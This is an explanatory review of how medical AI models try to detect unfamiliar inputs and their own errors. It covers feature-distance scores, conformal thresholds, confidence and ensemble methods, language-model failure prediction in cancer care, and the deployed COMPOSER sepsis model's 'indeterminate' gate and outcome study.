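Lotfi, Nikouei Mahani and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Imaging with Normalizing Flows*, tried the same approach on MRI scans of adult brains. They trained a network to tell the most aggressive gliomas, a kind of brain tumour, from lower-grade ones, then fitted a flow to the network's features and tested whether the flow could pick out scans unlike the training data.

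| Foreign scan | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Abdomen or lower spine | 1.00 |
| Brain tumour scan with added noise | 1.00 |
| CT scan of the head | 0.99 |
| Children with brain tumours | 0.81 |
| Healthy adults | 0.63 |
| Brain tumour scan at reduced resolution | 0.62 |
| Brain tumour patients in sub-Saharan Africa | 0.60 |
| Stroke patients | 0.59 |

The gate is perfect at flagging abdominal scans but close to chance at flagging stroke scans. The model should not be applied to stroke patients at all, because it can only answer "high-grade tumour" or "lower-grade tumour" and both are wrong. The patients from sub-Saharan Africa do have gliomas, so the model's two categories apply to them, but their scans differ in quality and the disease presents differently. The score barely distinguishes either group from the training data. Lotfi and colleagues trained on only 274 scans, and a network trained on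 more might have more informative features. But the survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) notes a similar tendency for Mahalanobis scores, which are usually good at detecting changes in how an image looks and poor at detecting changes in what it shows.

A network trained for one task tends to discard information that doesn't help with it. If two inputs have identical features, every score computed from those features is identical, whichever formula the developers choose. If the features come from the layer just before the answer, the model also gives both inputs the same answer. That is fine when the difference between the inputs is irrelevant to the task, as a pacemaker may be for a model that detects fluid around the lungs. When the difference decides the diagnosis, at least one answer is wrong and the score does not flag the error.

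Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, measured how much the choice of layer matters. They trained networks to find fluid around the lungs on chest X-rays without pacemakers or other devices, then tested whether a Mahalanobis score could pick out X-rays with pacemakers. The AUROC was 0.571 at the last hidden layer, where researchers commonly compute the score, and 0.751 at the best layer. They also trained networks only on men's X-rays and tested whether the score could pick out women's. The AUROC was 0.556 at the last hidden layer and 0.722 at the best layer, which was not the layer that worked best for pacemakers.

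Anthony and Kamnitsas found the best layers by checking against the foreign films, which a developer can't do for problems nobody has anticipated. They therefore suggest running several detectors at different depths and rejecting an input if any of them flags it. Each extra detector adds its own false alarms, so the developer has to set several thresholds at once. In their demonstration, they again used foreign films to tune these thresholds.

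It is also unclear whether a gate should detect these films. If the model finds fluid equally well in men and women, a layer that separates the sexes only adds needless deferrals. The Mahalanobis formula can make this worse, because it magnifies differences in directions where the training data barely vary. Suppose all the training films came from one scanner, and the average brightness of each film varies with a standard deviation of 1 unit. A film from another scanner that is 7 units brighter than the training mean has a Mahalanobis distance of at least 7, farther out than Ben, even if brightness has no effect on the model's answer.

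*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that feature-distance methods have errors no refinement can remove, because they test whether an input's features lie far from the training features, not whether the input came from a different distribution. This is a strong objection if the aim is to detect every input from a different distribution. A hospital has the narrower aim of finding the inputs on which the model is unreliable. Ignoring some differences helps with that, provided that the network ignores the right ones, but one cannot tell from the score alone whether it does.

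### Detectors trained on foreign examples

The same paper argues that only a few features help to identify foreign inputs, and that a model usually can't learn which ones without foreign examples. Some developers therefore supply such examples. In *Tumor-anchored deep feature random forests for out-of-distribution detection in lung cancer segmentation*, Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan (2025) built a detector called RF-Deep for a model that outlines lung tumours on CT scans. They worried about scans of the wrong body part reaching the model by mistake, and about other chest diseases that resemble tumours.

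The model usually outlines supposed tumours even in a foreign scan. RF-Deep uses these outlines to place four cubes, each about 13 cm wide, in each scan. It collects 1,488 features per cube from five stages of the outlining network. A random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote, then estimates the probability that each cube comes from a foreign scan. The developers train the forest on both lung-cancer scans and foreign scans. The scan's score is the average probability over its cubes.

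The test used 2,056 CT scans, of which 140 showed lung cancer. The table gives the share of foreign scans that each detector wrongly accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of lung-cancer scans. The Mahalanobis detector uses features from the same network but no foreign examples. The last column shows RF-Deep's results when the researchers left that kind of foreign scan out of its training.

| Foreign scans | Number | RF-Deep AUROC | Accepted by RF-Deep | Accepted by Mahalanobis | Accepted by RF-Deep, kind left out |
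|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest, blood clot in the lung | 1,225 | 0.958 | 15.2% | 45.1% | 25.7% |
| Chest, patients without COVID-19 | 120 | 0.933 | 25.5% | 58.5% | 43.2% |
| Kidney cancer | 489 | 1.000 | 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.7% |
| Healthy pancreas | 82 | 1.000 | 0.0% | 2.8% | 0.2% |

Both detectors reject nearly all the abdominal scans. On chest scans, examples of foreign scans help a lot. About 20 foreign scans and 20 lung-cancer scans were enough to bring the average AUROC above 0.90, so collecting the examples need not take much work. Rangnekar and Veeraraghavan also found that only a small fraction of the 1,488 features were consistently useful across the different kinds of foreign scan, which fits the argument that a detector needs examples to find the useful features.

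Hospitals will also see patients with diseases the developers didn't anticipate, so the last column is more realistic. In that column, RF-Deep still accepted fewer foreign chest scans than the Mahalanobis detector, but it accepted 43% of those from patients without COVID-19 (uncertainty range roughly 24% to 54%). That range overlaps the one for Mahalanobis, so RF-Deep's advantage is less certain on unfamiliar diseases than on familiar ones. Each kind of foreign scan also came from its own public collection, so the forest may partly have learned how each collection's scans were made, such as when the contrast dye was injected, rather than what disease they show.

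This approach worked less well for the eye-surgery team. Their detector was trained on four kinds of artificial corruption and matched the Mahalanobis score in a test that included the same four. It did worse on corruptions absent from its training data, and much worse on real faulty recordings. RF-Deep had the advantage of training on real scans, and the kinds of scan absent from its training data were still ordinary CT scans.

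RF-Deep also has no region to examine when the model outlines nothing, which happened on roughly a tenth of the foreign scans. Its developers suggest treating a missing outline as a warning. That makes sense if every patient sent to the model has a confirmed tumour, but it would be a poor rule for a model that searches for tumours in people who may not have one.

### Thresholds and the conformal p-value

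The simplest way to set a threshold is to score some held-out cases and take a high percentile, as the chest X-ray team did with the 95th. Conformal prediction is a more exact version of the same idea, and the sepsis model COMPOSER uses it in its gate. The developers set aside $n$ calibration cases that played no part in building the score. When a new case arrives, the gate counts how many calibration cases have scores at least as extreme and computes a conformal p-value:

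$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of calibration scores at least as extreme}}{n + 1}$$

Suppose there are 199 calibration cases and 4 of them are at least as far from the training data as the new patient. Then $p = (1 + 4)/200 = 0.025$. A gate at the 5% level rejects every case with a p-value of 0.05 or less, so it rejects this one. It would have accepted the patient if 10 or more calibration cases had been at least as far away.

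The 1 in the numerator represents the new case, which joins the 199 calibration cases to make a group of 200. If nothing distinguishes the new case from the others, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so the chance that it is among the ten most extreme is 10/200, or 5%. This holds for any score, however crude, and the scores don't have to be normally distributed. The gate does need enough calibration cases. With only ten, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, so a gate at the 5% level would never reject anything.

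*ConfHit* (2026), which uses the method to check the output of generative models, states its two conditions. Developers must build the score without the calibration cases, and the calibration cases and the new case must be exchangeable, meaning that any ordering of them is equally probable. The calibration cases must be separate because the cases used to fit a score usually come out closer to the training data than new cases of the same kind. If developers calibrated on the training data, the threshold would be too tight and the gate would reject more than 5% of ordinary patients.

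Under these conditions, the gate rejects at most 5% of in-distribution inputs on average, where the average also covers the random choice of calibration cases. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) point out in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* that this may not satisfy a user who has only one calibration set. With 199 cases, the true rejection rate is typically within about 1.5 percentage points of 5%, and a little under half of all calibration sets give a rate above 5%. Bates and colleagues offer adjusted p-values that keep the rate within the limit for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%, but the adjustment can make the gate less sensitive to out-of-distribution inputs.

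They also warn against pooling the p-values to test whether a hospital's scans as a whole have changed. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values, assumes they are independent, but these all depend on the same calibration cases. If the hospital pools p-values from three times as many new scans as it has calibration cases, a test that should raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so about 20% of the time.

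Even when the guarantee holds, most of the rejected cases may be ordinary. Suppose 100 of 10,000 scans are unlike the training data and the gate rejects all of them. If it also rejects 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 scans, then 83% of the 595 scans it sends to a radiologist are false alarms.

The guarantee does not limit how many out-of-scope inputs the gate accepts. A gate that ignored the scan and used a random number as its score would still have valid p-values and reject 5% of ordinary chest films, as guaranteed, but it would also accept 95% of foot X-rays. The gate rejects a larger share of out-of-scope inputs only if the score is good, and the conformal method does not supply the score.

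The 5% limit also stops applying when new cases come from a different source. At a hospital with another make of scanner, the gate might reject 40% of the films, including many that the model would read correctly. The hospital could bring the rate back to 5% by calibrating on its own recent films. But the gate would then accept about 95% of the hospital's films, however much they differ from the training data, which defeats much of its purpose.

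The guarantee also does not cover the model's accuracy on the accepted cases. The calculation uses only the similarity scores, so the gate would accept and reject the same patients even if the model were wrong about all of them.

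## Whether dissimilar inputs are the ones a model gets wrong

A similarity gate reduces errors only if the model does worse on unfamiliar cases than on familiar ones. Similarity, confidence and correctness are separate properties of a case and can occur in any combination, so this condition is plausible but may not hold. One hypothetical example is a model that sorts skin lesions into melanomas and harmless moles, trained on dermoscopic images, which doctors take through a lit magnifier held against the skin.

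| Similarity | Confidence | Answer | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Right | A typical melanoma |
| High | High | Wrong | An early melanoma that looks just like an ordinary mole |
| High | Low | Right | An irregular mole, of a kind common in the training data, where half of such lesions were melanomas; the model leans towards "mole" |
| High | Low | Wrong | Another irregular lesion of that kind, with the same answer, which turns out to be a melanoma |
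| Low | High | Right | An obvious melanoma in a phone photograph |
| Low | High | Wrong | Blood under a toenail, which the model labels a melanoma (the training data contains no nails) |
| Low | Low | Right | A badly blurred mole; the model leans towards "mole" |
| Low | Low | Wrong | A badly blurred melanoma; the model leans towards "mole" |

A similarity gate and a confidence gate would both defer the two blurred images. The similarity gate would also defer the phone photograph and the toenail, while the confidence gate would also defer the two irregular lesions. Neither would defer the early melanoma, because its nearest neighbours in the training data are moles and "mole" is the best guess from the image alone.

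A model also gets familiar cases wrong when the link between signs and outcome changes. Suppose a model learned from hospital records that pneumonia patients with asthma rarely die, because the hospital sent them straight to intensive care. At a hospital that treats such patients on an ordinary ward, their records look the same but their risk is higher. The model confidently underestimates that risk, and the similarity score does not flag these patients.

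The value of a similarity gate therefore depends on how many of a model's errors occur on inputs unlike its training data, such as the toenail, and how many occur on inputs that resemble it, such as the early melanoma.

### Why a model can be confident about unfamiliar inputs

The last layer of a typical classifier computes a number $z_k$ for each possible answer. The softmax function turns these numbers into probabilities:

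$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The simplest confidence score is the largest of these probabilities. They always add up to 1 across the answers the model can give, so the model cannot answer "none of these". *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* gives the example of a model trained only to tell cats from dogs, which may confidently mislabel an aeroplane if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs.

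A model's confidence can even rise as inputs get farther from the training data. Suppose a model predicts a disease from one blood marker $x$ with the formula $p = 1/(1+e^{-2(x-5)})$, and all the training patients had values between 3 and 7. A patient at 5.0 gets a probability of 50%, and a patient at 6.0 gets 88%. If a nurse leaves out the decimal point and enters 50 for the first patient, the probability jumps to practically 100%. The training data supports the curve only between 3 and 7, but the formula gives a probability for any value. Neural networks usually end with a step of the same form, so features far from the dividing line between classes produce high confidence.

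An ensemble offers another kind of confidence score. Developers train several models on the same data, for example from different random starting points, and treat disagreement among them as a warning. The total uncertainty of the averaged prediction $\bar p$ then splits into two parts:

$$H(\bar p) = \overline{H(p)} + I$$

$H$ is entropy, which for two possible answers runs from 0 bits (certain) to 1 bit (fifty-fifty). The first part is the average entropy of the individual models, and $I$ measures their disagreement. If two models both give melanoma a 50% probability, the total is 1 bit and none of it is disagreement, so the case appears ambiguous under both models. If one gives 99% and the other 1%, the average is still 50% and the total is still 1 bit, but 0.92 bits of it is disagreement.

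Ensembles can detect unfamiliar inputs to the extent that their members disagree more on those inputs than on ones like the training data. But the members learned from the same examples, so they may make the same mistakes. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* adds that disagreement shrinks as the training set grows, and that with unlimited data the plausible models would all agree, even on unfamiliar inputs. In a demonstration, more training data made unfamiliar inputs harder to detect for a model that averages over many plausible final layers, which works on the same principle as an ensemble.

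Low confidence is an equally poor sign of novelty. Many pictures in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, show several objects, and classifiers label them with low confidence. These pictures come from the same source as the training data, but the same paper found that confidence-type scores barely separated them from images from other sources, with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

### The skin-lesion stress test

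*Stress testing reveals gaps in clinic readiness* (Young, Fernandez and colleagues, 2021) reports these problems in a medical setting. The team trained networks to tell melanomas from moles, and the networks matched or outperformed dermatologists on standard test images. The team then showed its main model two kinds of growth absent from its training data: actinic keratoses, which are scaly patches caused by sun damage, and seborrhoeic keratoses, which are harmless and often waxy.

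The model was less confident about the keratoses than about moles, but its confidence did not differ significantly between keratoses and melanomas. A confidence threshold low enough to accept most melanomas would therefore probably accept most keratoses too. The team also trained models with a built-in option to decline a case, and these declined keratoses no more often than melanomas.

In the same study, the main model also gave inconsistent answers on familiar lesions. In one group of patients seen by teledermatology, 79 lesions had several photographs each, and the model's answer changed between photographs for 24 of them. In the same group, rotating or flipping an image or changing its brightness or contrast changed the answer for 16 of 101 lesions. When two pictures of one lesion get different answers, at least one answer is wrong, and it is hard to see how a similarity score could be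 used to identify which. The model was right on 77.2% of these patients' images, whereas the validation data had led the team to expect 90.7%.

Young and colleagues also found that a model trained only on dermoscopic images matched dermatologists on ordinary photographs. A gate based on similarity to the training images might well have rejected most of those photographs.

The networks in that study are now old, but newer ones have similar trouble. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* tested 14 image classifiers, including more recent designs. When thresholds were set to accept 95% of familiar images, confidence-based scores also accepted more than 60% of foreign images on average.

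*When AI and Experts Agree on Error* (2026) found 823 dermoscopic images that every model it tested misclassified. If each model's errors had fallen on images at random, all the models would have misclassified roughly 0 to 3 of the same images. The paper's title attributes the shared errors to ambiguity in the images, although models with similar designs and training data would also tend to fail together. In either case, an ensemble cannot flag an image on which all its members give the same wrong answer.

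### Evidence that distance goes with error

Comparisons of whole datasets support the premise that models make more errors on inputs unlike their training data. The Digital Mammographic Imaging Screening Trial produced 108,230 mammograms from four groups of scanners. When researchers train a model to grade breast density using one group's images, its accuracy on the other groups tends to fall as the average distance between their features and the training features grows.

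This correlation can help a clinic decide whether to use a model with its scanner. It compares only a few group averages, so it does not show which patients' images the model will misread. Suppose a model errs on 10% of images from its own scanner and on 20% from a more distant one. A gate that rejects every image from the distant scanner discards four right answers for each error it removes. To do better, the gate would need a score that also separates right from wrong answers among images from the same scanner.

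Similarity is more likely to predict individual errors when the input has been damaged. In the eye-surgery tests described earlier, corrupting the sensor recordings made them look strange and destroyed the information the model needed, so using a good similarity score to reject them could keep the error low.

Some of the best-known evidence from patients' records involves the GRACE score, which estimates the risk of death within six months for people who arrive at hospital with a heart attack or unstable angina. In *Identifying unreliable predictions in clinical risk models*, Myers, Ng and colleagues (2020) proposed an "unreliability score" to accompany it. They built it on 13,777 patients from the original development data and tested it on 29,286 others.

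They fitted one multidimensional bell curve to the development patients who died and another to those who survived. From each curve they drew at least a million simulated patients and computed their GRACE predictions. This gave a second estimate of risk: how often patients with a given GRACE prediction $\hat y$ should die if the bell curves are right. Unreliability is the gap between the two estimates:

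$$U = \left| P^G(\text{death} \mid \hat y) - \hat y \right|$$

In the 1% of patients with the highest unreliability, the gap was more than 11 percentage points. GRACE underestimated these patients' risk, and its prediction errors were significantly larger than for other patients. *Toward Clinically Useful AI*, the team's summary for a general medical audience, describes the model's performance in this group as close to random guessing, while performance in the other 99% held up. The team concluded that the data represents these patients poorly and that doctors should not use GRACE for them.

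The method does not fully support that conclusion. The second estimate depends on the patient only through $\hat y$, so two patients with the same GRACE prediction have the same unreliability, however common or rare their characteristics are. $U$ is therefore a kind of confidence score and does not directly measure whether a patient resembles the training data. Part of the drop to near-random performance may also occur because selecting patients by $U$ means selecting them by their GRACE predictions. If those predictions are close together, the model has little basis for ranking the patients. The underestimated risk is better evidence that $U$ identifies patients for whom GRACE is misleading.

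A gate at this level would also leave most errors in place. If the prediction error in the worst 1% were five times the average, those patients would account for only 5% of the total error. Myers and colleagues warn that a low $U$ does not guarantee accuracy, because the two estimates can agree and both be poor.

The same study tested the "trust score", which does use distances to training patients. It is the distance from a new patient to the training patients who had the opposite of the predicted outcome, divided by the distance to those who had the predicted outcome. A low score means the patient looks more like people for whom the prediction would have been wrong. On the GRACE data, the model had about the same prediction error for the 1% of patients with the lowest trust scores as for the rest. It also ranked them by risk about as well, although it underestimated their risk.

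A second model, which predicted strokes in hospital, had a lower average error on the least trusted 1% of patients than on the others, and ranked them better. A gate would need the opposite result. This is weak evidence, because the data contained only 85 strokes among 16,618 patients. The trust score also measures relative closeness, so a patient 100 units from one group and 200 from the other gets the same score as a patient at distances of 1 and 2. A plain distance might have done better.

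### Errors on familiar cases

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested two networks on chest X-rays from the hospital that supplied the training data, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, and on X-rays from Stanford and Hanoi. On the NIH X-rays, about 65% of the findings that the networks flagged were wrong according to the labels. One would expect few errors on these X-rays if errors were concentrated among unfamiliar inputs.

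Accuracy changed in both directions at the new hospitals. For one of the networks, AUROC averaged over the shared findings fell from 0.857 to 0.824 at Stanford but rose from 0.829 to 0.893 in Hanoi. The rise does not prove that the network read the Vietnamese films better, because several radiologists agreed on the labels there, while software extracted the NIH labels from written reports. Noise in the NIH labels probably inflates the apparent error rate at NIH. But the results do not support the idea that errors rise steadily with distance from the training hospital.

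Some of the worst failures came from a poorly set cutoff, which no input-by-input gate would fix. At Stanford, the same network caught 1 of 121 cases of fluid in the lung tissue, after catching 42% of such cases at NIH. It still ranked the Stanford films well, with an AUROC above 0.82, but the cutoff for reporting the finding was much too high for them. The remedy is to reset the cutoff, since deferring the strangest films would have left nearly all of these patients with a false negative.

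Chapagai and colleagues also measured how well a model's confidence identifies individual errors, using the margin between its output and its cutoff as the confidence score. The margin separated correct flags from false ones with an AUROC between about 0.61 and 0.69, depending on the network and the hospital. In Hanoi, keeping only the half of one network's flags with the largest margins cut the share of false flags from 56.6% to 42.1%, which is useful but leaves many errors. The study did not test a similarity score, so it cannot show whether similarity or confidence identifies errors better.

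It did test heat maps, which mark the parts of a film that most influenced an answer. In Hanoi, one of the networks was more reliable when its heat map concentrated on the chest. At NIH, among answers with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong. An error detector tuned at NIH therefore did worse in Hanoi with the heat maps than without them. The relation between a similarity score and errors could also change from one hospital to another, so a hospital would have to check it on its own patients.

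A high similarity score can also reflect where an image came from instead of what it shows. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* describes a test for this on tissue images from five hospitals.

 

The classifier in this 2025 paper labels each image by its nearest neighbours in the training set, and the researchers examine the neighbours behind each wrong answer. If the hospital made no difference, about one in five of those neighbours would come from the image's hospital. A larger share means that the features group images partly by hospital and that this grouping contributes to the errors. A slide could then have many close neighbours because the same laboratory stained them all, even if none of them shows the same cancer.

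### Detecting foreign inputs and detecting errors

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* questions whether a score can identify an input that differs from the training data, but a hospital needs to know whether the model's answer will be wrong.

A film showing a disease that the model has no label for is dissimilar to the training data, and the model always gets it wrong because none of its labels fit. A film showing a familiar disease but taken on an unfamiliar scanner is also dissimilar, yet the model may still classify it correctly. A perfect detector of dissimilar inputs would flag every film from that scanner, including those the model classifies correctly, and would miss every error on ordinary films.

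Experiments outside medicine suggest that a method that is good at detecting foreign inputs is not necessarily good at detecting a model's errors. *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) cites several studies in which methods designed to detect foreign inputs did worse at detecting a model's errors. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, cite further work in which improving the detection of foreign inputs did not reliably improve the detection of errors.

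The 2025 critique recommends making models robust to mild changes, such as a new scanner, instead of flagging them. But training a model to detect unfamiliar inputs can make it less robust to these changes. One common technique trains the model to give low-confidence predictions on a set of unrelated images. In the paper's test, this improved detection of most kinds of unfamiliar object but cut accuracy on altered images of familiar objects by more than 10%. A comparable hospital model would be better at rejecting foot X-rays but worse at reading chest X-rays from a new machine.

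Li and colleagues instead combine two scores, one for the input's familiarity and one for the model's confidence, and accept the model's answer only if both scores pass their thresholds. In the skin example, this gate would defer the toenail for low familiarity and the irregular lesions for low confidence. On general image benchmarks, the familiarity score helped noticeably with inputs very unlike the training data, but added little for foreign inputs that were close to it.

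With the best thresholds, two scores can never do worse than one, because a developer can set the second score's threshold to accept everything. But the evaluation uses the pair of thresholds that turned out best, whereas a hospital has to choose a pair in advance. The evaluation also counts every accepted foreign input as an error, which is reasonable for pictures of unknown objects but would be too harsh for a readable film from a new scanner.

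Simply adding the scores is less dependable. In the 2025 critique, the sum of a Mahalanobis score and the largest output probability did better than either score alone for some models on one set of foreign images, but had no clear advantage on others. *CORE* (2026) argues that such combinations are fragile because both scores come from the same features, so a flaw in the features can damage both.

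*CORE* instead splits the features into a part that determines the model's output and a remainder that does not affect it. Two images can match exactly in the first part, and so get the same answer with the same confidence, while the remainder shows that only one of them resembles the training data. This helps detect foreign images. But if the disease is familiar, an unusual remainder isn't in itself a reason to expect an error, because it doesn't affect the answer. None of these combinations would detect the early melanoma, which passes both checks.

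### General-purpose language models

Developers of general-purpose language models rarely let outsiders inspect the training data, so a hospital usually can't measure how similar a question is to it. Access might not help much, because the training text covers so many subjects that a question about almost any disease would probably have close matches, some of them outdated or wrong. A hospital could instead compare each question with cases on which it has tested the model, train a second model to predict failures, or let the language model itself decline to answer some questions.

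*A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a failure predictor of this kind for cancer care. It tested nine models on 2,005 treatment decisions, 1,586 from American cancer guidelines and 419 from published reports of colorectal cancer cases. For 42.1% of the decisions, none of the models gave the right answer.

Among the guideline questions, failure depended heavily on the kind of decision. When the choice was between treatment options at one point in a guideline, 21.7% of the questions were answered incorrectly by every model. When the patient needed to move to another section of the same guideline, the figure was 77.2%. The same automated process produced both kinds of question, so a similarity score based on wording might well miss the difference.

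Overall, the case reports were harder than the guideline questions (66.4% unsolved compared with 35.7%), but answers to them were graded against the treatment the patient's doctors had given. Journals tend to publish unusual cases, so a model that recommended a different treatment was not necessarily wrong.

Zhang and colleagues suggest running a "boundary classifier" beside the main model to predict whether it can handle each case. Cases beyond the boundary would go to a clinician, along with the model's reasoning. Because the classifier would learn from recorded failures, it would not have to assume that the model's errors fall on unusual cases. The team has not built or tested one. The nine models date from June 2025 to April 2026, and newer models may fail on different questions, so a hospital might have to retrain the classifier with each update.

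Updates can also change how often a model stops to request more evidence. On the guideline questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro did so 155 times, and its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, did so 4 times. Cases in which the model acted when it should have stopped rose from 56 to 158.

When a model abstains, the case may need more information or may need a clinician to take over, but an accept-or-defer gate treats both the same way. An irregular skin lesion, for example, may only need a biopsy. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) therefore let language models choose between making a diagnosis, requesting one more piece of information and deferring to a clinician. They tested three models, from the Qwen, Gemini and GPT families, on 50 synthetic patients, showing 25%, 50%, 75% or all of each record, for a total of 200 situations. The models did not all choose the same action in 137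 of these. When given the full record, Qwen still requested more information half the time, although none was left.

Yang and Wu also compared Qwen's results with those from a simpler setup in which it could only diagnose or abstain. In the simpler setup, it made 105 correct diagnoses and 32 wrong ones. With the extra options, correct diagnoses fell to 78, while wrong ones fell only to 30. Qwen's questions were not clearly better than random ones either. It went on to a correct diagnosis 43.8% of the time after an item it had chosen and 38.1% of the time after an item picked at random, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

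## Gates already used on patients

Most of the gates described so far exist only in experiments, but two emergency departments in San Diego have used COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model with a built-in similarity gate, on patients. In sepsis, the body's response to an infection makes its own organs fail. Sepsis accounts for about one in three hospital deaths, and treatment works better the earlier it starts, so many hospitals use software that checks patients' records and alerts staff to early signs. Such software often raises so many false alarms that staff stop trusting it. In *Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say "I don't know"*, Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues (2021) set out to reduce these alarms by giving unfamiliar records no risk score.

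*Making AI Algorithms Safer*, a post about this work, compares the gate to a circuit breaker, which cuts the power if someone plugs an appliance into the wrong socket, even if the appliance's label gives the right voltage. Similarly, the gate checks each record as it arrives, even if a written intended use already describes the patients the model is for.

### How COMPOSER works

COMPOSER makes a prediction for each patient every hour. It uses 40 variables, including heart rate, temperature, blood results and age, and passes them through three modules.

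The first module deals with old and missing measurements. A nurse may take a patient's pulse every hour, but a blood result may be a day old. COMPOSER carries the last value forward and multiplies it by a weight that shrinks with age:

$$w = \frac{2}{1+e^{\alpha^2 \delta/24}}$$

Here $\delta$ is the number of hours since the measurement, and the model learns a separate $\alpha$ for each variable. A fresh value has a weight of 1. If $\alpha$ is 1, the weight falls to 0.54 after one day and 0.24 after two. The variables are standardised to have an average of 0, so a low weight pulls an old reading towards the average. The model can therefore allow for a reading's age without directly using how often staff take measurements, which differs between hospitals. A small neural network then turns the weighted values into a representation of 40 numbers.

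The second module, the gate, compares the representation with two reference sets drawn from the training data, one of septic records and one of non-septic records. The team excluded records with too many missing values and records on which the model was badly wrong, such as a patient without sepsis who got a high risk score. It chose the cutoffs that gave the best detection results, counting a missed case of sepsis as worse than a false alarm. A new record can therefore count as unfamiliar even when the training data contains many like it, if the model did badly on them. This partly addresses the problem that similarity alone may not predict errors.

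To measure how unusual a record is, the gate adds it to a reference set and computes this score for every record $i$ in the enlarged set:

$$\eta_i = -\sum_{j \ne i} \frac{h_i \cdot h_j}{\lVert h_i \rVert \, \lVert h_j \rVert}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity of two representations, $h_i$ and $h_j$, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and −1 if they point in opposite directions. A record that resembles few others therefore has a high $\eta$. The gate then computes a conformal p-value, which here is the share of reference records at least as unusual as the new one.

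COMPOSER accepts a record if its p-value is above 0.05 for either reference set. Suppose 3% of the septic records and 20% of the non-septic records are at least as unusual as a new patient's record. The record is too unusual for the septic set but not for the non-septic set, so COMPOSER accepts it. If a record is too unusual for both sets, COMPOSER labels it "indeterminate" and gives no risk score.

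The third module, another small network, turns each accepted representation into a risk between 0 and 1. The system raises an alarm if the risk is above 0.561 in intensive care or 0.414 in an emergency department. The team chose these thresholds to catch 80% of septic hours in the training data.

The gate rejected between 14% and 25% of records in every group of patients the team tested, including patients from the hospital that supplied the training data. The 5% level suggests that it should reject at most 5% of ordinary records, but the conformal guarantee does not apply here, because the reference records come from the training data and the team filtered them. The filtering removed patients with many missing values, so an ordinary patient with many missing values may look unusual in comparison.

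### What the gate rejected

Shashikumar and colleagues used records of 515,720 patients from intensive care units and emergency departments at two American health systems. They trained the model on part of the data from UC San Diego and tested it externally on data from Emory University Hospital in Atlanta. Across all groups, the gate marked roughly 20% of non-septic hours and 8% of septic hours as indeterminate. In intensive care, it marked 25–28% of non-septic hours and 12–14% of septic hours as indeterminate, compared with 14–16% and 7–10% in emergency departments.

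The gate rejects fewer septic hours, which makes sense because the team tuned the reference sets to avoid missing sepsis. Staff also tend to measure sicker patients more often, so those patients' records probably have fewer gaps. If so, the gate tests whether a record is complete enough to use as well as whether the patient is unusual.

A rejection may last only an hour, since COMPOSER reassesses the patient when new data arrives. The 2021 article therefore also reports the share of septic patients for whom the gate rejected every septic hour, which left the system no chance to warn staff in time. The median share across the groups was 1.1%. COMPOSER missed between 4% and 10% of septic patients in total, so most of the patients it missed had been scored but never crossed the risk threshold.

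At Emory, COMPOSER raised 0.043 false alarms per patient-hour in intensive care, 85.5% fewer than the 0.296 of a baseline neural network. In a 20-bed unit, that would be fewer than one false alarm an hour instead of about six. In the emergency department, the reduction was 77.9%.

These figures do not isolate the effect of the gate, because the baseline used the same variables as COMPOSER but lacked both its time-weighting module and its gate. The article includes a diagram of COMPOSER without the gate, but its main text gives no results for that version.

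A rough calculation suggests that the gate did not produce the whole reduction in false alarms. Rejecting one patient-hour can prevent at most one false alarm. In Emory's intensive care units, COMPOSER raised about 25 fewer false alarms per 100 patient-hours than the baseline, and the gate rejected 25 to 28 of every 100 non-septic hours in intensive care. The gate could explain the entire difference only if the baseline would have raised a false alarm in nearly every rejected hour.

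Other results in the same comparison improved much less. AUROC rose from 0.910 to 0.925 in intensive care. The share of alarms that were correct rose only from 23.0% to 24.3%, which is hard to reconcile with the 85.5% drop in false alarms. If COMPOSER had caught as many septic hours as the baseline, that drop should have made about two-thirds of its alarms correct. The two measures presumably count alarms differently, which makes it harder to judge how much difference staff would notice.

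Shashikumar and colleagues also compared COMPOSER with a commercial sepsis alert from Epic, which supplies UC San Diego's electronic records. In intensive care, COMPOSER raised 78% fewer false alarms. In the emergency department, where the hospital later used it, the false alarm rates were nearly equal, at 0.047 and 0.050 per patient-hour. But COMPOSER warned earlier there, typically 2.1 hours before a doctor ordered antibiotics, compared with 0.6 hours for Epic's alert.

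### The outcome study

The main evidence from patients is a before-and-after study, *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* (Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues, 2024), although Physician's Weekly reported after the 2021 article that the team planned clinical trials. COMPOSER went live in two UC San Diego emergency departments on 7 December 2022. The study covers 6,217 patients with sepsis, 5,065 from the 705 days before that date and 1,152 from the 145 days after it.

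When a patient's risk exceeded the threshold, an alert listing the main reasons for the score appeared the next time a nurse opened the patient's chart. The nurse could answer that there was no suspected infection, that treatment or tests were already under way, or that they would notify a doctor immediately. The system produced about 235 alerts a month, or 1.65 per nurse. Nurses closed only 5.9% of them without an answer, and more than half the time they said they would notify a doctor.

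After COMPOSER went live, 9.5% of patients with sepsis died in hospital. A statistical model predicted that 11.4% would have died without it, a difference of 1.9 percentage points (95% interval 0.3 to 3.5), or 22 fewer deaths over the five months. Staff also followed the full sepsis treatment protocol more often, in 53.4% of cases compared with an expected 48.4%.

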